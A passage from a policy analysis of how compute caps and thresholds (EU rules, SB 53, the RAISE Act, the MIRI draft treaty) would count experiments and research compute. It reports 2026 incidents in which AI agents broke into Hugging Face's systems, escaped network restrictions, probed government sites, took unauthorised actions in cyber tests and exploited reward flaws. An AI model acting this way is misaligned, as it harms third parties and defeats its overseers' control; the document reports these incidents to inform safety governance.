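The rule would spare developers a lot of bookkeeping, and the Commission has no equivalent. Most experiments already fall outside the count under the two questions, and the 20% is a share of the compute that would otherwise count, so the rule is not a general exemption for experiments.

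Omissions and measurement errors can compound. If a developer leaves out techniques that use 20% of its total compute, the true figure is 1.25 times what it reports. If it also underestimates the rest by a factor of 1.18, the true figure is about 1.48 times the reported one. For a model near 10²⁵ FLOP, this might delay notification. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with the same rules would let a developer use nearly 1.5 × 10²⁶.

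Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the Commission's 30% margin alone would allow a developer to use 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extra 3 × 10²⁵ is most of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A cap could avoid this by requiring the upper end of a developer's estimate to stay below the limit. With a 30% margin, the developer would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have a good reason to measure more accurately.

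## Rules and halts that apply to a whole developer

The European Union applies its duties to each model separately. California and New York also start from a model's training compute, but they impose some duties only on companies above a certain size. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own research, and their choices about what to stop are useful examples for anyone drafting a limit on a whole developer.

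### What California and New York count

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. It covers "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

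If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is a frontier model. The developer might have used another 5 × 10²⁵ on sweeps and ablations beforehand, but neither experiments nor failed runs are on the list. The more natural reading leaves experiments out, because California measures the compute that went into one model and an ablation trains a different one. A lawyer could still argue that the word "includes" leaves the list open.

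Steps lost in a restart probably do count in California, since the chips performed them during the original training run. As under the EU guidelines, compute from an abandoned large run would not count toward a replacement that started from random weights. However, if the abandoned run had already passed 10²⁶ operations, the resulting model may itself be a frontier model, because the definition of a frontier model does not depend on release.

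New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its drafters first defined a large developer by compute spending. In the State Senate's bill text, a large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate in training frontier models". An earlier Senate print also required one of those models to have cost more than $5 million in compute.

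This clause doesn't mention experiments or failed runs either, and a sweep on a one-billion-parameter model is not "training frontier models" in any ordinary sense. Someone could argue that the sweep is part of training the frontier model it informs, but that stretches the wording.

Which reading applied would have mattered most for mid-sized companies. Suppose MiniMax and Z.ai had each trained a frontier model and kept spending at the yearly rates estimated earlier. MiniMax would take about three years to reach $100 million if only final runs counted, and about eight months if all research compute counted. Z.ai would take nearly four years or about six months. OpenAI, at its 2024 rate, would pass $100 million within three months either way.

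The clause also set no time period, so a developer's total could only grow. That works for a threshold, but a cap on a lifetime total would eventually stop all development.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's test of gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the act's final definition of a frontier model again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and again starts the count with the original training run.

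Revenue is easy to check, and a company can't lower it by relabelling an experiment. But it has little to do with how much research a company does. A laboratory funded by investors rather than sales could run more experiments than OpenAI without qualifying as a large developer in either state.

The amendment also cut the maximum civil penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. That may be enough to enforce a duty to disclose information, but many developers would regard it as a modest fee for exceeding a compute cap, given that GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated $390 million.

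### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most proposals for regulating advanced AI start by defining a category of models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this one of the few concrete ideas that industry and government have mostly agreed on. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

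An incident in July 2026 supports the case for company-wide rules in one respect. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was unreleased. Duties that began at release would therefore have come too late, whereas a company-wide duty to secure research clusters would have applied from the start, to small experiments as well as final runs.

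The case for a company-level rule also gets stronger as progress depends less on the size of one run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that while larger pre-training runs drove progress, regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities. If improvements come from many smaller pieces of work, one model's compute reveals less, but a company's total would still include that work.

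A law of this kind needs a trigger, and total research spending is an obvious candidate. Like a compute total, it includes failed runs and sweeps without assigning them to models. But OpenAI's 2024 figure could be anywhere from $4 billion to $7 billion, depending on accounting choices. OpenAI would exceed a $1 billion trigger anywhere in that range, but nobody could tell whether it had complied with a $5 billion cap.

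Dollars are also a poor unit for a cap because a fall in chip prices would loosen the cap without any decision by the regulator. A dollar trigger has a milder version of this problem, since cheaper chips would let a developer do more research before any duties applied.

One objection to company-level rules is that a company that spends little could still build a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1 cost about $0.3 million to train on top of its base model, and a small company that started from published weights might do something similar. The rules could also cover a large retailer that spends billions on AI for recommendations and warehouses but poses none of the risks that a frontier law addresses.

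CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees several advantages in using a model's compute as a trigger. Compute is linked to capability, and a trigger set at the level of today's largest models would automatically exempt smaller developers. CSET also considers compute "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify". The disputes over discarded branches and synthetic data suggest that it is harder to define than CSET claims, though it is still easier to measure than most alternatives.

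A developer near its limit could also set up an affiliate, or pay a contractor or fund a university group to run its sweeps. A company-level rule would have to count compute that others use on the developer's behalf, and it isn't obvious which arrangements that should cover.

California and New York have found a reasonable compromise on thresholds by testing both whether a company has a frontier model and how much revenue it has. A small company with a frontier model has some duties, and a large one has more. A cap can't copy this approach because it has to limit some quantity of research, which revenue doesn't measure.

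### OpenAI's August pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes four restrictions:

- It immediately paused the use of frontier models on research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.
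- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after those two weeks.
- It held back many training jobs and evaluations for Astra, its next flagship model, until it could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first.

While the largest run was on hold, smaller-scale training and evaluations went ahead, partly to test the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. A researcher comparing learning rates on a small model with no tools could probably have carried on.

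Two weeks later the situation had partly reversed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back "some smaller experimental training runs". It did not explain why. Most likely, the large run had met the new security requirements and the small ones had not, since engineers would naturally secure the most important run first. If so, whether a run was held back depended less on its size than on the security of the system it ran on.

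The pause also led to a use of compute that isn't clearly training, experiments or serving customers. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on its stronger models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a per-developer cap counted monitoring, a developer could free some of its allowance by monitoring its models less closely. An exemption for monitoring would be easier to police than one for safety experiments, because monitoring rarely if ever produces a better training method as a by-product.

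Investigating the break-in also took compute. Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 2 million to 7.5 million chip-hours, and the upper figure is close to what Ai2 used for all of Olmo 3. A developer shouldn't have to choose between investigating an accident and training its next model, so a cap should probably exempt such work if the developer logs it separately.

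### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

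The sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI paused all training of those models, including any pre-training. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could continue, because a model learning to predict text uses no tools. Press reports took the first reading, but OpenAI's account of what it restarted fits the second somewhat better. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, with no mention of pre-training. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may not have had a pre-training run under way. Either way, a legal halt would need to name the stages of training it covers.

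The length of the pause is also uncertain. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, hours after a separate disclosure. The affected run may therefore have stopped permanently on 20 September, while other work paused for only about six days.

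During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. It used its strongest models for these tests, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The tests presumably involved tool-using inference with the most capable models, which the pause had otherwise stopped, so OpenAI appears to have made an exception for work meant to show that training could safely resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred.

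OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company planned to use a new run instead, with additional alignment measures and tests. OpenAI therefore discarded the old run for safety reasons rather than poor performance.

A good argument against counting every failed run is that it discourages developers from starting again when they find a serious problem. Suppose a run needs 100 units of compute and the developer finds the problem after 60. Under a per-developer cap that counts both runs, finishing the flawed model uses 100 units of the allowance in total, while starting again, the safer choice, uses 160. If the regulator refunds the 60 units from the abandoned run, both choices use 100, and the cap no longer discourages the developer from starting again.

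Refunding the compute used in all failed runs would be much too generous, because developers learn from ordinary failures and would have an incentive to report more of them. The regulator could limit refunds to runs that the developer stopped after a documented safety incident, and require the developer not to reuse the weights. Even then, the developer would keep what it had learned. OpenAI's new run might also start from the same pre-trained model as the old one, in which case only the reinforcement learning steps would qualify for a refund.

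### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's summer halt was narrower. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in July and August, the company and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations, briefly paused its own, and for several weeks stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models.

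An environment here is a set of tasks on which a model practises, together with the method for scoring its attempts. One training run can use many environments, so Anthropic could halt the risky ones and continue the run with the rest. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems, such as letting the model earn rewards without doing the task. By 31 August, most of the paused exercises had resumed, but some were still waiting for human review or further changes.

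News coverage may have given a different impression. Nolan (2026) describes the same halt as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds much closer to what OpenAI did.

Anthropic's measures in November applied to other stages of development. The company delayed pre-training of its next flagship model while smaller-scale research continued. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause on releases need not reduce research compute, and could increase it if chips that would have served a new model to customers were used for experiments instead.

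Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day period after it trains a model during which it may not use that model to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития ИИ* (2026). This rule restricts who or what does the research. An older model could run the same sweep during those two weeks with the same number of operations, and the sweep would count the same under a compute cap.

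InfoCity also reports that Amodei wants the United States to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. If such a law stopped only the next large run, developers could keep experimenting during the pause, as Anthropic is doing during its own delay.

### Run, purpose, model or company

These halts differ in what they would have meant for a researcher with a series of small experiments to run:

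| Halt | What decided whether work stopped | Effect on small experiments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Planned release, size of run, access to tools, security of the system | Many continued, some stayed on hold after the largest run restarted |
| OpenAI, September | Capability of the model and probably its use of tools | Stopped on the most capable models, probably continued on small ones |
| Anthropic, summer | Risk of the training environment | Stopped in the risky environments only |
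| Anthropic, delay to pre-training | Stage of training | Continued |
| Anthropic, pause on releases | Release to the public | Not affected |

A single large run is the easiest thing to halt because everyone involved knows what it is. Even so, OpenAI's staff were unsure on 20 September whether to stop the run, and about two and a half hours passed between a reviewer acknowledging the alert and someone stopping it by hand. Smaller runs are harder to track, and OpenAI had to review them individually.

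Purpose is a weaker basis for a rule imposed from outside. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to models "intended for deployment", so an identical run on a research model could have continued under that wording. OpenAI knew its own plans and had little reason to deceive itself about them, but a regulator would see only what the developer wrote down, and plans change. The priority for safety work in August raises the same difficulty, though it probably did little harm because OpenAI was deciding which jobs to move first, not exempting any permanently.

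A line based on the model is easier to check, because job logs should show which weights a job loaded and whether it had access to tools. Such a line also fits the risk that led to these halts, since a model with one billion parameters is unlikely to break out of a research cluster during a learning-rate test. Under a cap meant to slow progress, though, the same line would leave out the small experiments that improve the next frontier model.

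Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped all its research, so the halts are not a direct test of a company-wide limit. Such a limit might still be needed, because stopping a run on 50,000 chips for two weeks frees 16.8 million chip-hours, about twice what Ai2 used for Olmo 3, including all its experiments. Heath reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause, but the company's posts of 18 August and 1 September do not give the number of chip-hours it freed or what it used them for. A rule that stopped only the large run would have let OpenAI use all the freed chip-hours on experiments.

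## Experiments under proposed international caps

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves what to halt and for how long. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would instead forbid all training above a fixed size, in one case possibly for decades. Each agreement's other restrictions would determine whether developers could use the freed chips for experiments.

### The MIRI draft agreement

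The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. It has three limits on training:

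- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. This is meant for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, many of which will have taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the facility.

These limits are low compared with the compute used to train existing models. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the maximum for a training run, and DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are low partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, and partly because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

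The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It makes no exception for weights the developer later discards, so ablations and failed runs count as training runs. The definition also gives "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as an example, so a large sweep seems to count as one run, with the compute of all its parts added together. But the draft doesn't specify how large a search must be to qualify, and it has no general rule for adding up separate small runs.

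In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that the experiments behind Chinchilla took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP in total. If the whole series is counted as one search, it is ten times the level at which inspectors must approve it. If it is counted as 400 separate runs, they average about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and most of them would need no approval.

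A developer might also train a large model in slices, stopping just below 10²² FLOP each time and resuming from the saved checkpoint. A hundred slices would make a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. The sensible reading is that all the slices belong to one process, but the draft should make this explicit. Steps lost in a restart probably count as well, as they do under California's law. A developer that planned a run of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and lost 9% to crashes, the loss estimated earlier for OPT-175B, would exceed the limit.

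The draft separately requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor its use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on somewhat optimistic assumptions about efficiency. In a year, such a cluster could therefore complete 50 unmonitored runs just below the approval level, for a total of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

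A declared facility with 100,000 H100s could do far more. It could complete a run of just under 10²² FLOP every 100 seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is more than twice the rough estimate of all the compute OpenAI used outside final training runs in 2024. The limits on run size and cluster size would therefore leave a lot of room for experiments.

The draft closes most of this gap by directly restricting research into training improvements that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute they need. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, including architectures, optimisers and ways of preparing data.

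Under these rules, a developer could compare learning rates for an approved optimiser, but would need permission if the sweep was large enough. Testing a new optimiser that might substantially cut training compute would be restricted research even on a single chip. OPT-175B took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would have needed approval. The draft allows small pre-approved changes, so the inspectors might have agreed in advance to let its developers lower the learning rate during the run. Their switch to a simpler optimiser would have been lawful only if that optimiser was on the approved list.

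The draft deals with experiments mainly according to their purpose, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether an experiment will lead to a significant improvement. To check compliance, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of many of them. They concede that a small group using ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

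### Other proposed limits

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The limit applies to the total compute "going into any AI model output", so it counts both training and running the model. Aguirre would also limit a model's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and require developers to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

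Whether an experiment goes into a model's output is open to argument. An ablation's weights never do, so a narrow reading would exclude it, while a broad reading would count everything that influenced the model, including the ablation. Ai2 would stay under the limit on either reading, since all its H100 hours for Olmo 3 come to about 1% of the limit. OpenAI might not, because the estimated 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP it used outside final runs in 2024 would exceed the limit if a regulator attributed all of it to one model.

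Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose letting a single international institution develop advanced AI and banning everyone else from training above a threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold applies to the total computation used for a model's training run. Their definition does not mention experiments or repeated runs, and they explicitly leave the rules for enforcing the ban to others. They expect cloud providers to block oversized runs, so providers would need to know which jobs belong to the same run.

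Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that research results can be dangerous in themselves. They warn that if the institution found ways to get the same capability from smaller models, others could apply those methods to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. They therefore propose that the institution vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries.

Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites it among proposals for compute thresholds above which developers must report training or may not train at all. Barnett's paper builds on the MIRI draft and keeps its limit on training runs, chip monitoring and research restrictions, but does not set a number for the limit.

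| Proposal | Limit | What it applies to | Are small runs added together? | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | One training run | Probably for large hyperparameter searches; no general rule | Clusters above 16 H100s; research on better training methods |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute going into a model's output | Depends on how broadly one reads "going into" | Speed at which a model runs |
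| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | One model's training run | Not mentioned in the definition | Chip tracking and export controls; advanced research in one institution |

### The compute behind 36 innovations

An agreement that counted experiments would slow progress in algorithms only if researchers needed more compute than it allowed. Barnett tested this by looking at how much compute past innovations had taken. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each method, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware where he could.

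The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Eight of these are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so their inventors only had to run a few steps to show that they worked.

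The largest entry, an early version of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. Every innovation in the catalogue therefore took less compute in total than the MIRI draft would allow for a single run, and 24 of the 36 took less than the draft's 10²² FLOP threshold for requiring inspectors' approval.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a cap. He found that a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This conclusion supports the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, which Barnett co-wrote, but he published the full catalogue, so others can check the counts.

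Excluding negligible entries, the compute behind each innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 per year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used rose by a factor of 2.14 per year. Chip performance for the same money improved by a factor of only about 1.3 per year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting better value. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

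### Problems with the inference

A figure of one half for the whole catalogue hides how much has changed. Grouping Barnett's entries by date gives the following numbers of innovations whose reported experiments would have fitted under each cap:

| Cap on total compute for one innovation | 2014–2019 (10 innovations) | 2020–2023 (18) | 2024 (8) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 7 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
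| 10²² FLOP | 9 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 16 | 3 | 29 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 | 18 | 8 | 36 |

None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP. This may be partly because DeepSeek produced five of them, and a company with a large cluster can test an idea on large models even when small ones would do. The 2024 result is still a good reason not to assume that half of future innovations would be possible under such a cap.

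The "half" figure for eight H100s appears to leave out 13 of the 36 innovations, because the catalogue gives no hardware speeds for them. Of the 23 with listed speeds, 13 fall below the speed of eight H100s. The omitted innovations include 10 of the 12 that took more than 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, so repeating the multi-token prediction experiments on them would take nearly four years.

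Barnett describes a FLOP cap as a limit on the total compute an actor may use in a given period, for example 10²¹ FLOP per month, but he compares the cap with one innovation at a time. DeepSeek's five innovations, all published in 2024, together took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Each would have fitted under an annual cap of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but if DeepSeek did all the experiments in that year, it could have completed no more than two of the five under that cap.

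A per-run cap at the same level would have allowed more innovations than Barnett counts, because his totals add up all the runs in a paper, and most of those runs are smaller than the total.

The catalogue also misses work that never reached a paper, such as failed ideas and preliminary tests. If the true compute was ten times the reported amount, a cap of 10²² FLOP would have allowed 18 innovations instead of 24. If it was a hundred times the reported amount, the cap would have allowed 14. Both figures assume that entries with negligible compute stay negligible. The effect on recent work is proportionally larger, as a tenfold undercount would reduce the number of 2024 innovations possible under 10²⁴ FLOP from eight to three.

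Later validation also takes compute, since a developer will want to confirm that a method still works before using it in an expensive run. The catalogue lists two methods twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's own work. For fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply missing text, the original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP and DeepSeek's validation took 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's work took a little under half as much compute as the original. Validation therefore seems to take substantial compute, but two cases are too few to give a reliable ratio.

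Two other points support Barnett's conclusion. Researchers could have used less compute than they did. With a tight allowance, they would choose smaller models, stop unpromising runs earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The growth in compute per innovation is also weak evidence that innovations need more compute than they used to, because Barnett's data show that researchers with larger clusters used more compute.

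The catalogue also doesn't show how post-training innovations would fare under a cap, because Barnett left them out. He notes that post-training used much less compute than pre-training at the time, but that this might change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. His sources are public papers, and the companies with the most compute may rely on unpublished methods that took far more compute to develop.

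### The case that research compute limits progress

People who think research compute is the main constraint could accept every number in the catalogue. They think researchers have more ideas than they can test and can't easily pick out the best ones in advance. Each successful experiment might be small enough to run under a cap, and the cap might still slow progress a great deal because a laboratory would test fewer ideas each year. Barnett's method can't detect this slowdown because it starts with the ideas that succeeded.

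Small tests can also give the wrong answer. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish methods that help at any scale from methods whose benefits appear mainly in large runs. They measure a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed without the method ÷ compute needed with it

They class mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as dependent on scale. They estimate the gain at about sevenfold and argue that the benefits are greatest in runs above 10²³ FLOP. A researcher limited to 10²¹ FLOP might find little improvement and give up on the method.

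They also trained small language models of two sizes with different combinations of methods. The methods they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The methods they expected to work only at large scale made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. This improvement with size fits their theory, but the experiments didn't reach the sizes at which the theory predicts a large benefit.

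Their treatment of the transformer is less convincing. They class it as dependent on scale, yet they estimate its gain at a factor of 20 to 50 from the original paper's translation experiments. The smaller transformer in those experiments needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an older model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. A researcher could therefore have seen a very large gain under any of the proposed caps, even if the method later became more valuable in larger models.

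Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on hardware might slow progress but would not stop it entirely. Developers' spending also gives the opposing view some support. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion outside final runs in 2024, which it would hardly have done if it thought a tenth of the experiments would teach it nearly as much. However, that sum also paid for synthetic data and unreleased models. Amodei's view that smaller-scale research would only partly make up for Anthropic's pre-training delay also suggests that experiments cannot fully replace large runs.

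Nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve when research compute stays flat or falls, so past rates of progress don't show how fast they would improve under a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. But over much of the same period, training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year, and research compute probably grew quickly too.

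### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

If developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates of this yearly gain ranging from 3 to 60 times. At 3 times per year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP just over four years from now would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. At 60 times per year, this would take just over one year.

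A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² within four years to hold capability constant. Eventually the limit would be so low that small, unmonitored clusters could reach dangerous capabilities. Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because a treaty can't make researchers forget a method. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

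Counting experiments could slow this erosion. By how much depends on how strongly progress responds to compute, which a simple formula can illustrate. Let s be the share of research compute that a cap leaves, and let a measure the strength of the response, from 0 (none) to 1 (progress falls in proportion to compute):

yearly efficiency gain = 3^(s^a)

With no cap, s is 1 and the gain is threefold. If a cap removes 90% of research compute, the results are:

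| Strength of the response (a) | Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 times | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 13 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 26 |

With these illustrative values of a, even a weak response would give governments about two more years, and a strong one more than twenty. The disagreement over research compute therefore matters more for a cap than the exact number of innovations that would have fitted under it.

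If the agreement limits only large runs, developers may use the freed chips for experiments. Suppose this raises research compute by a fifth. With a at 0.5, the yearly gain rises from 3 to about 3.3, and the limit loses its effect roughly four months sooner. The change is modest because final runs used only a small share of the compute before the limit.

Counting compute has an advantage over restricting research by topic because a compute limit would apply to experiments whether people or AI systems designed them. Barnett warns that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. The limit could also include the compute that AI systems used to design the experiments. It would not stop an AI system from finding methods that take almost no compute to test, as is true of a quarter of the methods in Barnett's catalogue.

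### The level at which a cap would slow progress

A limit on single runs, at any proposed level, would do little to slow research on algorithms. Even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is more than the compute used in all the reported experiments for any one innovation in the catalogue, so the MIRI draft needs its separate restrictions on research.

An annual limit on all of a developer's compute could slow the largest companies even if it were set much higher. OpenAI used perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for research in 2024, including final runs, and a limit below that would have forced it to cut some of this work. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have removed more than 90% of its compute outside final runs, even if it had trained no large model. A cut that size would probably slow its progress noticeably. The same limit would still have allowed experiments like DeepSeek's five, which used about 0.5% of 10²⁶ FLOP as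 reported, or about half of it if the unreported work was a hundred times larger than the reported work.

Blocking most individual innovations would take a far lower limit. At 10²³ FLOP per year, a developer could have completed only three of the eight innovations from 2024 using their inventors' methods, and would have had to do the two larger ones in separate years. But that limit is less than a tenth of the compute used in Olmo 3's final runs, so it would also stop developers from training models that a non-profit laboratory can build today. Researchers would also adapt to the limit, and Barnett's older entries suggest that some important methods could still be developed under it.

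In pre-training research, a cap that counts experiments would probably start to slow the leading companies at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP per year, but even a cap of 10²³ would not stop algorithmic progress. The upper end of that range is based on OpenAI's compute in 2024 and will be higher for companies that have grown since. A cap on each developer also does not limit the number of developers. A hundred laboratories with 10²⁴ FLOP each could together run 10²⁶ FLOP of experiments, and if they published the results, each could use the best methods that any of them found.

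## A per-run cap and a per-developer cap applied to the same accounts

Suppose a developer spends a year training a language model and doing other research. The table breaks down its compute for the year, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures are invented, but the final run takes 22.5% of the total, almost exactly the share estimated for MiniMax.

| Work | Compute (units of 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 8 |
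| Post-training of the same model | 1 |
| Steps lost in restarts | 0.4 |
| Abandoned first attempt at the model | 3 |
| Sweeps and scaling experiments for the model | 3 |
| Ablations for the model | 4 |
| A second model, never released | 6 |
| Unrelated exploratory research | 14.6 |
| Total | 40 |

### A cap of 10 units on each run

Under a per-run cap of 10 units (10²⁵ FLOP), whether the released model is lawful depends on how much of this work the regulator attributes to it.

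| Work counted | Count for the released model | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training and post-training | 9 | Yes |
| The same, plus restarts | 9.4 | Yes |
| The same, plus the abandoned attempt | 12.4 | No |
| The same, plus sweeps and scaling experiments | 15.4 | No |
| The same, plus ablations | 19.4 | No |

The abandoned attempt takes the total over the cap. As under the EU guidelines, a rule that counts the compute used to produce the final weights would leave out all 3 units only if the developer started again from random weights.

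Under a broad count, the final run and the experiments behind it would have to fit within 10 units. If the developer cut everything in proportion, the final run would shrink from 9 units to about 4.6. If it kept the final run at 9, it would have 1 unit left for the restarts, failed attempts, sweeps and ablations that now take 10.4. In either case, the developer could use the freed chips for unrelated research, so even the broad count would not limit its total compute.

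The narrow count restricts little besides the size of the final run, which could grow from 9 units to 10. With ten times as many chips, the developer could train the same model and use 391 units on everything else, or train 40 models of 10 units each. Neither would violate a per-run cap, because it doesn't limit the number of runs.

### A cap of 40 units on each developer

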